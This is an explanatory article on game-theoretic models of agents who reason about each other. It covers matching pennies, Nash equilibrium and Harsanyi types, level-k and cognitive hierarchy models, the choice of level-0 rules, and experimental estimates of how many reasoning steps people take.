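# Finite-depth models of agents who model each other, and the fixed-point alternative

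## The regress of mutual modelling and two ways to end it

In game theory and artificial intelligence, the regress of mutual modelling is the endless chain that arises when agents try to predict each other: A models B, who models A modelling B, and so on. It occurs when each agent's best action depends on what the other will do and each reasons about the other's choice, as with two firms setting prices, two poker players or two trading programs. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces the formal study of such nested beliefs to game theorists of the 1960s, and the first AI versions to the 1980s and early 1990s.

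No agent can take infinitely many steps of reasoning, so a theory needs a way to end the regress before it can make a prediction. One way is truncation, in which the modeller stops at some finite depth and gives the lowest agent in the chain a simple fixed rule, such as choosing at random. The other is to find a fixed point, a set of strategies or beliefs that stays the same when every agent responds to it. Nash equilibrium is the best-known example. A children's game with two coins shows why a theory needs one of these methods.

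### Matching pennies

Ann and Bob each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal their coins at the same time. Ann wins Bob's penny if the coins match, and Bob wins Ann's if they differ. Each cell of the table gives Ann's payoff (what the outcome is worth to her), then Bob's.

| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Ann shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

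A strategy is a complete rule for choosing. In a single round, "show heads" is a strategy; over many rounds, a strategy specifies what to show after every possible history of play. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given the other players' strategies. Ann's best response depends only on q, the probability that Bob shows heads. Heads earns her q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average and tails earns her 1 − 2q, so she should show heads if q is above one half and tails if it is below. Bob wants the coins to differ, so he should show tails if he thinks Ann is more likely to show heads.

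The problem is how Ann arrives at q. Suppose she leans towards heads. If Bob anticipates this, he shows tails. If Ann anticipates that, she shows tails too. Bob then does better with heads, which makes heads better for Ann as well. After four steps of reasoning, Ann is back where she began, and further steps only repeat the cycle.

Ann could instead try to learn q from Bob's past play. Suppose she considers two hypotheses, that Bob flips his coin fairly and that he shows heads three times in four, and gives each a starting probability, or prior, of 0.5. Bob then shows heads. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of heads under it (0.5 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.75) and rescales the results to sum to one. The probability that Bob favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and Ann's forecast of heads next time rises from 0.625 to 0.65.

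This works well if one of Ann's two hypotheses describes Bob. If he is keeping a tally of her choices, neither does, and he will switch to tails if he can guess that she now favours heads. Ann could add a third hypothesis, that Bob is a Bayesian learner who is modelling her, but she then has to specify his list of hypotheses, which includes Ann herself.

The players can escape the regress by randomising. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each option, such as 60% heads and 40% tails. If both players show heads half the time, each earns zero on average and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. It is the only one in this game. If Bob showed heads more than half the time, Ann's best response would be to always show heads. Bob's best response to that would be to always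 show tails, which contradicts the assumption that he mostly shows heads. The same reasoning rules out Bob showing heads less than half the time. If Bob stays at one half while Ann shows heads 55% of the time, Bob could gain 0.1 per round by always showing tails, and Ann could gain nothing by changing. Since neither can gain more than 0.1, the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.1.

In *Equilibrium points in n person games* (1950), John Nash proved that a game with finitely many players and options always has an equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The proof maps each combination of strategies to the combinations that are best responses to it. In matching pennies, if the players can choose only heads or tails, there are four combinations, and applying the mapping repeatedly cycles through them forever. Mixed strategies add all the combinations in between, and Kakutani's fixed-point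 theorem then guarantees that at least one combination is among the best responses to itself.

When Bob plays fifty-fifty, Ann would earn just as much by always showing heads as by mixing. The equilibrium requires her to show heads with probability one half because that keeps Bob indifferent between his choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a long dispute over whether players randomise or whether the probabilities express their opponents' uncertainty about a definite choice. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, take the second view unless the game includes a randomising device. On that reading, "Ann plays one half" is a claim about Bob's beliefs, and an equilibrium is already a fixed point of beliefs as much as of strategies.

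### Beliefs about beliefs, and types

Ann's full set of beliefs about Bob forms a belief hierarchy. Her first-order belief assigns a probability to each of Bob's choices. Her second-order belief is a joint probability distribution over Bob's choice and his first-order belief about her, and each later order adds another layer. The distribution must be joint because Ann needs to know which choice goes with which belief to judge whether Bob is rational, and she can't work that out from separate probabilities for the two.

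In matching pennies, the players know the payoffs and are uncertain about each other's choices. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) considers players who don't know each other's payoffs. Player 1 then needs an expectation about player 2's payoffs, another about player 2's expectation of player 1's payoffs, and so on. Harsanyi blamed this "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" for the slow progress of the theory of such games.

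The remedy was to combine everything private to a player that affects their choice, including their beliefs, into a single label called the player's type. Chance draws all the types at once from a joint probability distribution that every player knows. Each player sees only their own type and uses the distribution to work out the probabilities of the other players' types. In Harsanyi's example of two firms competing on price, the draw determines each firm's costs, its finances and how much it finds out about its rival. Because the firms start from one shared distribution, they never have to write out the infinite sequence.

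One label can hold an infinite hierarchy, as Mertens and Zamir proved in 1985 by constructing a space of all such types. Brandenburger and Dekel gave a simpler construction in 1993, which Dekel and Siniscalchi retrace. It starts with coherent hierarchies, in which Ann's second-order belief agrees with her first-order belief about what Bob will show, and so on at every higher order. A coherent hierarchy determines one probability distribution over pairs made up of Bob's choice and Bob's *entire* hierarchy. The construction also requires Ann to be certain that Bob's hierarchy is coherent, certain that he is certain hers is coherent, and so on. Each remaining hierarchy is then a type, each type is a belief about the other player's choice and type, and every possible belief of this kind is included.

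A small case shows how much a few numbers can carry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with one type of Ann and two types of Bob, and its numbers fit matching pennies once the options become heads and tails. Bob's first type is certain that Ann will show heads. His second type gives heads only 0.2. Ann's belief is this:

| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First type of Bob** | 0 | 0.5 |
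| **Second type of Bob** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Adding up the columns shows that Ann expects tails with probability 0.9, so she should show tails. Tails is the best response for Bob's first type, but his second type expects tails from Ann and should show heads. Ann therefore assigns a probability of only 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 to Bob making a best response. There is only one type of Ann, so both types of Bob know exactly what she believes. The first type is certain that she expects tails but will show heads anyway, so he takes her to be irrational. Every higher order of belief follows from the same few numbers.

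A type describes a hierarchy of beliefs, but it doesn't determine which hierarchy Ann should have. Mutual certainty of rationality doesn't determine this either. Suppose Ann is rational, is certain that Bob is, is certain that he is certain that she is, and so on at every order. In matching pennies, these assumptions exclude nothing. Heads is right for Ann if Bob shows heads, which is right for Bob if he expects tails, which is right for Ann if she expects tails, which is right for Bob if he expects heads. The same four-step loop that kept Ann from deciding therefore justifies every option. Nash equilibrium adds the requirement that the beliefs be correct, and Dekel and Siniscalchi conclude that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce equilibrium play. Something else, such as a long history of play, has to make the beliefs correct.

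### Why two programs that simulate each other never finish

If we replace Ann and Bob with programs that can read each other's code, the obvious design for Ann's program is to run Bob's and show whatever it shows, and the obvious design for Bob's is to run Ann's and show the opposite. Ann's program then starts a copy of Bob's, which starts a copy of Ann's, which starts another copy of Bob's, and no copy ever returns an answer. A program that runs another to the end takes at least one step more than the other does. For both to finish, each would therefore have to take more steps than the other, which is impossible however fast the hardware is.

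There are two separate problems here. The first is the method, which fails even in a friendly game where both players win if the coins match. "Both heads" and "both tails" are consistent answers in that game, but two programs that simulate each other never reach either. The second problem is particular to matching pennies, where no consistent answer exists for programs that don't randomise, because Ann's output would have to both equal Bob's and differ from it. Even a method that could predict outputs without running the programs would therefore have no correct prediction to give.

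Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) write in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* that an agent with no limits on its optimality would have to model the other agent's modelling of it. They compare the resulting self-reference to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will finish (the halting problem).

### Cutting the chain or closing it

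The practical way to end the regress is truncation, which uses a depth counter. Each simulated copy gets a depth one lower than its caller's, and the copy at depth zero answers from a fixed rule without simulating anyone. Albrecht and Stone describe the general procedure, which fixes the prediction at the bottom level, computes the best response to it one level up, passes that response to the next level, and repeats until the top agent can choose its actual action. A time limit with a default answer has much the same effect.

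In matching pennies, if Ann at level 0, the bottom level, shows heads, then Bob at level 1 shows tails, Ann at level 2 shows tails, Bob at level 3 shows heads and Ann at level 4 shows heads again. Each level produces a definite answer, unlike the untruncated programs. But the answers never settle down as levels are added, so the prediction depends on the chosen depth. It depends just as much on the level-0 rule. If the level-0 Ann picks at random with even odds, Bob at level 1 is indifferent, and every level above him depends on how he breaks the tie. Level-k models of human players are truncations of this kind.

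To find a fixed point, a modeller requires every player's strategy to be a best response to the others' and solves for all the strategies at once, so there is no lowest level of reasoning to start from. In matching pennies, the solution is for each player to choose heads or tails with probability one half, and it stays the same however many steps of "he thinks that she thinks" one checks. For programs, the corresponding construction is the reflective oracle, which *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses to pick out one commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other.

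### What decides between them

Which approach does better depends mostly on the opponent. Suppose Bob habitually shows heads 60% of the time. If Ann plays the equilibrium, she gains nothing from his habit, but if her model captures it, she shows heads and earns an average of 0.2 pennies per round. If Bob instead reasons one step further than her model allows, he shows tails against her heads and she loses a penny every round, while an equilibrium player still averages zero. That safety is limited to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the friendly version of the game, two players who follow different equilibria (one showing heads, the other tails) both earn nothing.

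Neither approach is clearly easier to compute. Truncation requires more computation as depth increases. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that an agent who considers up to M models of the other at each of l levels has to solve on the order of M to the power l planning problems, so ten models and three levels mean about a thousand. Fixed points are easy to find in matching pennies but can be hard to find in other games. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a way to reach it. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no step-by-step rule for adjusting strategies that meets a few minimal conditions can lead to equilibrium in every game.

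The two methods also make different assumptions about the other agent. Truncation requires guessing the bottom rule and the depth. Albrecht and Stone point out that it also has each agent believe it reasons more deeply than the other, which cannot be true of both. Equilibrium requires the other player to be at the same equilibrium. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object that a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and that an equilibrium does not specify how to respond to someone who isn't playing it. The standard type framework has a similar problem because it treats every player as reasoning to infinite depth; Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, extends it to players who stop earlier. Harsanyi's shared distribution is an even stronger assumption. Albrecht and Stone grant that it makes for elegant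 analysis but call it impractical for designing an agent that will meet strangers, who have not agreed on a distribution beforehand.

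## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

A modeller building a finite-depth model has to specify what the agent at the bottom does and what each agent above it believes about the depth of the others. Economists who want to predict how people play games mostly use level-k or cognitive hierarchy models, which usually have the same rule for the bottom agent but differ in what the higher agents believe.

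### The level-k model

The level-0 rule is a probability distribution over the available choices, usually a uniform one. A level-1 player best-responds to that rule, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. A level-k player is certain that everyone else is at level k − 1. When a level has several equally good choices, economists often add a tie-breaking rule. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, instead keep the whole set of best responses as the prediction and allow the next level any belief over it.

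The usual illustration is a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so players have no reason to guess higher than that. If nobody does, they have no reason to guess above 44.4 either, and repeating the argument leaves only zero, the Nash equilibrium. Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, credit Rosemarie Nagel with the first laboratory experiment designed to study this kind of reasoning, in 1995.

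Suppose level-0 players guess at random, with an average of 50, and the group is large enough that one player's guess barely moves the average. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses two thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

### The Poisson cognitive hierarchy

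Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, kept the random level 0 and the best responses but changed the beliefs. Their level-k player thinks the others occupy all the levels from 0 to k − 1. If f(h) is the true share of players at level h, the level-k player gives each lower level h the probability

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

and gives zero to level k and everything above it. The player is right about how common the shallower levels are relative to one another, and overlooks everybody else.

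Camerer and colleagues model the share of players at each level k with the Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average level. The share at each level relative to the level below, f(k)/f(k − 1), equals τ/k, so it falls as k rises. They expect this decline because working memory is limited and a level-k player has to do all the lower levels' calculations before starting on their own. The distribution also has only one parameter, τ. When they estimated a separate share for each level up to 7, the Poisson version's log-likelihood (a measure of fit) was within 1% of the more flexible model's in four of five data sets.

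With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player gives level 0 a probability of 0.223 / (0.223 + 0.335) = 0.4 and level 1 a probability of 0.6. The player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player gives levels 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.276, 0.414 and 0.310, expects an average of 35.9 and guesses 23.9.

| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Guess in level-k | Average expected in cognitive hierarchy | Guess in cognitive hierarchy |
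|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | none | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 34.3 | 22.8 |

The guesses fall more slowly in the cognitive hierarchy model because players expect some of the others to be at each lower level. A level-3 player expects 28% of the others to guess at random and 41% to guess 33.3, which raises the average the player expects. The share of others expected to be exactly one level below also shrinks, from 60% for a level-2 player to 31% for a level-3 player and 13% for a level-4 player, so the step from level 3 to level 4 lowers the guess by about one point, compared with five in level-k.

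The two models also differ in how accurate deeper players' beliefs are. A level-4 player in level-k is certain that everyone is at level 3, when only 13% are. In the cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 player overlooks 44% of the population, a level-3 player 19% and a level-4 player 7%, so beliefs become more accurate with depth. The average guess is weak evidence for either model, though, because they disagree most about levels that few players reach. With the same shares of players, level-k predicts an average of 30.3 and the cognitive hierarchy 33.5. Camerer and colleagues acknowledge that level-k fits data about as well as their model, but they object that its players' beliefs become less accurate with depth and that it makes implausible predictions in some games.

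All these numbers depend on the group being large. With two players, the lower guess always wins, so anyone above level 0 should pick zero in either model.

### How much rests on the level-0 rule

In the guessing game, every prediction is proportional to the level-0 average. If level-0 players average 75 instead of 50, levels 1 to 3 guess 50, 33.3 and 22.2 in level-k, and 50, 40 and 35.9 in the cognitive hierarchy. In level-k, a guess of 33.3 comes from a level-1 player if the level-0 average is 50 and from a level-2 player if it is 75, so an observer who sees only the guess can't tell which level produced it. The cognitive hierarchy is more sensitive to the level-0 average because players at every level above 0 give level 0 some direct weight. Raising that average by 10 points raises the level-3 guess by 4.8 points in the cognitive hierarchy, compared with 3.0 in level-k.

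In other games the rule can reverse the prediction. Camerer and colleagues discuss the stag hunt, in which players choose between a joint project (the stag) and a safe option (the hare). Choosing the stag pays 1 if everyone else chooses it too and 0 otherwise. The hare always pays x, which is between 0 and 1. Everyone choosing the stag and everyone choosing the hare are both equilibria, so equilibrium alone doesn't predict which will happen, but the cognitive hierarchy model does. Level-1 players assume that others choose at random. With one partner, the stag has an even chance of success, so they choose it if x is below 0.5. With two partners the chance is one in four, so x has to be below 0.25. Higher-level players make the same choice as level-1 players. If x = 0.4 and τ = 1.5, 89% of players choose the stag in pairs and 89% choose the hare in groups of three.

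Camerer and colleagues treat this as evidence for the model, since larger groups in experiments reach the worse outcome more often. But which equilibrium the model predicts depends entirely on the level-0 rule. If level-0 players chose the stag with probability 0.7, the thresholds would be 0.7 and 0.49, and groups of three would hunt the stag as well.

Despite this, almost everyone who uses these models has level 0 choose uniformly at random. This rule applies to any game without special knowledge. It also gives every choice a positive probability, which matters for fitting because a single observed choice with a predicted probability of zero makes the likelihood of the whole data set zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, object that uniform choice is often implausible, for instance when one option always pays everybody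 badly. They list a few exceptions in which researchers picked a rule by hand. In one game, players receive whatever sum they request, plus a large bonus for requesting exactly one shekel less than the other player. The level-0 player there requests the maximum. In one study of auctions, the level-0 player bids truthfully.

Wright and Leyton-Brown wanted a rule for level-0 play that a program could compute from the payoffs of any game. They considered only criteria that a player can apply without predicting that others will pursue their own payoffs, so that level-0 players do no strategic reasoning. Their simpler model uses four of these criteria, which select the action with the highest possible payoff, the action with the best worst case, any action that could lead to the most equal outcome, and the action that would give the highest payoff if both players chose it. A level-0 player mixes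 these with some random choice, in proportions estimated from data. The data covered 13,863 choices in 142 games from ten experimental studies, and each test used games left out of the estimation.

The new rule made level-k, the cognitive hierarchy and a noisy variant of the cognitive hierarchy much more accurate. Equality had by far the largest weight, followed by the best possible payoff. In a two-player stag hunt, equality doesn't favour either option, because both can lead to equal payoffs. The best possible payoff favours the stag and outweighs the worst-case criterion, which favours the hare. A level-0 player who follows this rule therefore leans towards the stag, and the threshold for level 1 rises above 0.5.

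The choice of level-0 rule also changes how sophisticated the population appears. With uniform choice or the four criteria, the median estimate of the share of level-0 players was 37%. When Wright and Leyton-Brown added graded versions of the criteria, which favour an action in proportion to how well it does, the estimate rose to 65%. They suspect that in models with a uniform rule, the higher levels had been approximating a better level-0 rule. If so, estimates of how many steps of reasoning people take depend partly on how good the level-0 rule is.

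Attempts to observe level-0 play directly have given conflicting results. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a guessing-game experiment in which Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman gave participants a reason to choose fast and revise later. The early choices did not differ significantly from uniform, but they count as level 0 only if hasty choices are unstrategic. Burchardi and Penczynski had teammates send each other arguments for a guess and classified the reasoning in the messages. The level-0 guesses they extracted differed significantly from uniform and closely matched what more sophisticated players believed level-0 players would do. This match gives some support for treating the level-0 rule as a shared starting point.

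### Noisy best responses

A best response is all or nothing. In matching pennies, Ann should show heads every time if she thinks Bob shows heads with probability 0.51, just as she should at 0.99. Real players make mistakes, and more of them when the mistakes are cheap. The standard way to represent this is the quantal best response, in which a player chooses action a with probability

exp(λ u(a)) / Σ exp(λ u(a′)),

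where u(a) is the expected payoff of a, the sum runs over all the available actions, and λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches an exact best response. If λ = 2 and Ann thinks Bob shows heads with probability 0.6, she shows heads 69% of the time. At 0.9 she does so 96% of the time.

A simpler method is to fix the error rate. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fits language models' choices with a level-k model in which a player makes a best response with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the remaining actions. With ε = 0.1, Ann would show tails 10% of the time in both cases, however much the mistake reduced her payoff.

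Researchers disagree about how much noise improves predictions. Camerer and colleagues left it out of their model because it needs an extra parameter and generally improved the fit only a little in the games they had studied. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that their noisy cognitive hierarchy, which also lets the share of level-0 players vary separately, predicted better than the plain versions under every level-0 rule they compared. The gap was much smaller with the better rules, so some of the noisy model's advantage probably came from compensating for a poor account of level 0.

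Quantal response equilibrium is a fixed-point model that also allows for noise. Players respond noisily, but their beliefs about one another's noisy choices are correct. In the cognitive hierarchy, players above level 0 choose exact best responses to their beliefs, but those beliefs need not be correct. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2009) connects the two by showing that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a model in which players differ in how sharply they respond to payoffs and underestimate how sharply others do.

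### Games with several moves

When players take turns, a move can contradict a player's fixed belief about the opponent's level. Suppose a level-2 player is certain of facing a level-1 player, and the opponent makes a move that no level-1 player would make. The level-2 player gave that move a probability of zero, so updating the belief with Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

Lin and Palfrey's dynamic cognitive hierarchy avoids this. Players start with the cognitive hierarchy's beliefs about all the lower levels and update them after each move. Level-0 players choose uniformly at every turn, so every possible move has some probability of coming from level 0 and Bayes' rule can always be applied. With τ = 1.5, for example, a level-3 player starts with probabilities of 0.276, 0.414 and 0.310 for levels 0, 1 and 2. If the opponent makes a move that level-0 players make half the time,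 level-1 players never make and level-2 players always make, the probabilities become 0.31, 0 and 0.69. No later evidence can raise the probability of level 1 above zero. If the next move is one that a level-2 player would never make, the level-3 player becomes certain that the opponent is choosing at random, even if the opponent is a deeper reasoner. Players above level 0 also look ahead, taking into account how everyone's beliefs will change as the game goes on.

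In *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, Schipper and Zhou (2023) repair the level-k model without Bayesian updating. Each player assumes the opponent has the highest level, below the player's own, that could have produced the moves so far. Schipper and Zhou suggest that this rule suits unfamiliar situations, while the cognitive hierarchy model may suit settings where people have had a chance to learn how common each level is. In an earlier model, from Ho and Su's *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games* (2010), players learn about each other's levels from past plays of the same game.

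When a player moves more than once, "uniformly at random" is also ambiguous. *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* (Battigalli, 2026) gives a small example. Player 1 can stop, which gives both players 2, or continue. Player 2 then makes two choices in a row, and both players get 7 if both choices are right and nothing otherwise. A level-0 player 2 who randomises at each step succeeds with probability 1/4, so continuing is worth 7/4 to a level-1 player 1, who stops. If player 2's two choices are merged into one choice among three plans (right then right, right then wrong, or wrong on the first step), the game is substantively the same, but the chance of success is now 1/3, continuing is worth 7/3, and player 1 continues. This kind of redescription does not affect Nash equilibrium. Battigalli shows that the discrepancy comes only from how level 0 randomises.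 It disappears if player 2's plans specify a second choice even after a wrong first one, because there are then four equally likely plans and the chance of success is again 1/4.

This matters for experiments, because researchers often ask participants to submit a complete plan instead of playing move by move. Lin and Palfrey work out the effect for the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. With three turns each, a level-0 player who randomises at every turn takes at the first opportunity half the time. A level-0 player who picks at random among the four possible plans (take at the first, second or third turn, or never) does so a quarter of the time. Higher-level players adjust to this, so the game should end earlier when people play it move by move. In García-Pola and colleagues' data on four centipede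 games, move-by-move play ended earlier in the three games where Lin and Palfrey's model predicts this, but not in the fourth, where it predicts no effect. Lin (2024) also found the predicted difference between two strategically equivalent versions of another game, in which players work out from each other's actions whether their own face is dirty.

### Limited thinking or low expectations of others

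In every version so far, each player above level 0 is sure that they reason more deeply than everyone else. Camerer and colleagues argue that players don't imagine others who think further than they do, because people have mental limits and don't always understand them. They argue that players also don't imagine others who think equally far, because people tend to be overconfident about their relative skill.

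Camerer and colleagues also considered dropping the second part, so that players recognise others at their own level. This brings back a small fixed point at every level. In the guessing game with τ = 1.5, a level-1 player would then expect 40% of the others to guess 50 on average and the remaining 60% to make the player's own guess, x. So x = 2/3 × (0.4 × 50 + 0.6x), which gives 22.2 instead of 33.3. They rejected this version because it was harder to solve, moved back towards equilibrium and fitted worse in the five data sets they compared.

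The word "level" remains ambiguous. A level-2 player may be unable to think a third step, or may see no point in it because the others won't get that far. Liu and Ziegler show that the second reading is enough to produce both models. They give each player a type, labelled with a level. Type 0 gets the same payoff whatever happens, so any choice is rational for it, including a random one. All other types have the game's real payoffs. Liu and Ziegler then restrict what each type may believe:

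- A player who thinks the opponent might be type 0 expects that type to follow the level-0 rule.
- A player of type k considers only types below k possible.
- For level-k, a player of type k is certain that the opponent is type k − 1.
- For the cognitive hierarchy, the player instead gives the lower types the probabilities g_k(h).

The first two restrictions apply to both models. Players are also rational and can reason to any depth. They assume that everyone is rational and that the restrictions hold, that everyone else assumes this too, and so on at every order of belief.

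Liu and Ziegler illustrate the result with this game, where the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |

Suppose the level-0 rule is Down for the row player and Right for the column player. Right always gives the column player a payoff of zero, so no one with the real payoffs would choose it. A type-1 row player still chooses Down, the best response to Right, and further thought doesn't change this, because type 1 is certain that the opponent is a type 0 with nothing at stake.

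The choices open to a row player of type 3 depend on the number of rounds of reasoning. After one round (the player is rational), all three rows are possible, since each is best against some column. After two rounds (the player also believes that the opponent is rational), Right is eliminated, and therefore Down is too. After three rounds, the player works out that a type-1 row player chooses Down and that a type-2 column player responds with Centre, and so chooses Middle, the best response to Centre. Further rounds change nothing. Liu and Ziegler prove the general result for level-k: with fewer than k rounds, a type-k player can only eliminate choices in the ordinary way, and with k or more, the player behaves exactly as level k. The cognitive hierarchy also emerges once the number of rounds reaches k, but with fewer rounds its predictions differ from ordinary elimination.

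Someone who behaves like a level-2 player may be capable of much deeper reasoning but expect little of it from others. Learning that the opponent is more sophisticated than expected should prompt such a player to reason further, but not a player who is already at the limit of their ability.

The framework also shows exactly what the level-0 rule contributes. Suppose a modeller keeps only the first two restrictions and doesn't know the rule. Liu and Ziegler prove that the choices that could then occur, at any level above 0, are exactly those that are a best response to some belief about the opponent. In the game above, the modeller could rule out only Right.

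## How many steps people and language models take

When people play a laboratory game for the first time, the level that best fits their choices is usually one or two. This level varies with the game, the participants and the assumed level-0 rule. It doesn't show whether people stop there because they can't reason further or because they expect others to reason through only a few steps.

### Guessing games

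In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran ten sessions of 15 to 18 participants, who chose numbers from 0 to 100. The target was half the average in three sessions, two thirds of the average in four and four thirds in three. Each group played four rounds and saw all the guesses after every round. The winner of each round received 20 Deutschmarks (about $13).

Researchers can use guesses from the two-thirds sessions to distinguish people who start from an average of 50 and take best responses (33.3, 22.2, 14.8) from people who start from 100 and keep ruling out guesses that are too high (66.7, 44.4, 29.6). When the target is half the average, the two starting points lead to the same numbers one step apart (25 and 12.5, or 50, 25 and 12.5), so researchers can't infer the starting point from the guesses. Nagel concluded from the two-thirds sessions that most participants did not start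 from 100.

The average first guess in those sessions was 36.7. Almost half of the participants guessed close to one step (30 to 37) or two steps (20 to 25). At most one in ten took three or more steps, and nobody chose the equilibrium of zero. The rest guessed around 50, above 50, or between the steps, so the step model describes the most common patterns but leaves many first-round guesses unexplained.

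Guesses then fell from round to round. In one two-thirds session the median went from 33 to 10. Nagel argued that the fall mostly didn't come from deeper reasoning, because two steps, measured from the previous round's average, remained the most common choice in rounds two to four. Nagel preferred a simpler account, in which a player who guessed above the target uses a smaller fraction of the last average next time, and a player who guessed below it uses a larger one. On average, 73% of the changes went in the predicted direction.

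The most common step is a coarse measure, though. By Nagel's own classification, a fair number of people took more steps in later rounds. Between the second and fourth rounds of the two-thirds sessions, the share of guesses at three steps rose from 12% to 25%, and the share at one step or fewer fell from 49% to 19%.

### Other games and other people

In *On Players' Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson (1995) studied symmetric games with three options per player. They defined five types of imperfectly rational player, who differ in how they model the others and in how well they can find the best option given that model. According to Nagel's summary of an earlier Stahl and Wilson experiment, people took one or two steps or played an equilibrium strategy.

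Stahl and Wilson's games also show how a fitted level can mislead. When Camerer and colleagues refitted the data with their cognitive hierarchy model, τ (the average level) was exactly zero in three games. In those games, no number of steps leads to the equilibrium option, yet many participants chose it. The model could account for these choices only by treating everyone as choosing at random, which predicts that one player in three will pick that option. Without those games, τ was 1.54.

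Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 2006 experiment with two-person guessing games recorded both the participants' guesses and the information they looked up before guessing. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013) surveys this literature and finds that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict people's first responses better than equilibrium does.

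Camerer and colleagues' 24 estimates of τ for guessing games have a median of 1.30 and a mean of 1.61. Across 60 other games the median is 1.55, with half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. The average hides large differences between groups of people:

| Participants | Number | Average guess | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| German students | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
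| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Analytical training seems to matter, and so does self-selection, since the newspaper readers had chosen to enter a contest. But Camerer and colleagues chose each τ only to match the average guess. With τ = 3.7, the model predicts that the game theorists' most common guess would be 16 and that their guesses would have a standard deviation of 9.2. Their most common guess was 0, and the standard deviation was 21.8. The game theorists look more like a mix of people who went straight to the equilibrium and people who guessed far above it than like people who each took three or four steps.

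People may also take more steps when more money is at stake. In a version of the game with an equilibrium of 72, τ roughly doubled when the stakes rose from $1 to $4 per person per round. But only 14 people played for the higher stakes, and the 90% confidence intervals overlap.

The difficulty of the game probably also matters. Goodie, Doshi and Young (2012) found deeper reasoning in simple competitive games. But Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished estimates below one step for signalling games, in which players also have to work out what a move reveals about the person who made it.

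### Ability or expectation

In Nagel's two-thirds sessions, the best first guess, given what the others did, was about 25. A participant who knew that the equilibrium was zero, saw that hardly anyone else would get there, and predicted the average perfectly would have guessed 25. That guess would have counted as two steps under Nagel's method. So a count of two steps can come from someone who can reason no further or from someone who understands the game completely.

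One way to separate the two is to change the opponent. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which the same people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other humans, so they were evidently able to choose lower numbers than they did against humans.

*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) builds a theory on this distinction. Each step of reasoning, k, has a cost c(k), which reflects the person's ability, and a value v(k), which depends on the game's payoffs. The person stops at the first k for which c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1). If the first four steps cost 2, 5, 9 and 14, and each is worth 10, the person takes three. If higher stakes make each step worth 15, the person also takes the fourth.

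The stopping point limits how deeply someone can play. A person who has reasoned three steps but expects a thoughtless opponent will respond to thoughtless play. Against an opponent who seems more sophisticated, the same person will use all three steps, because they haven't worked out any more. This also removes an oddity of the level-k model, which doesn't allow for a player who thinks the opponent reasons more deeply than they do.

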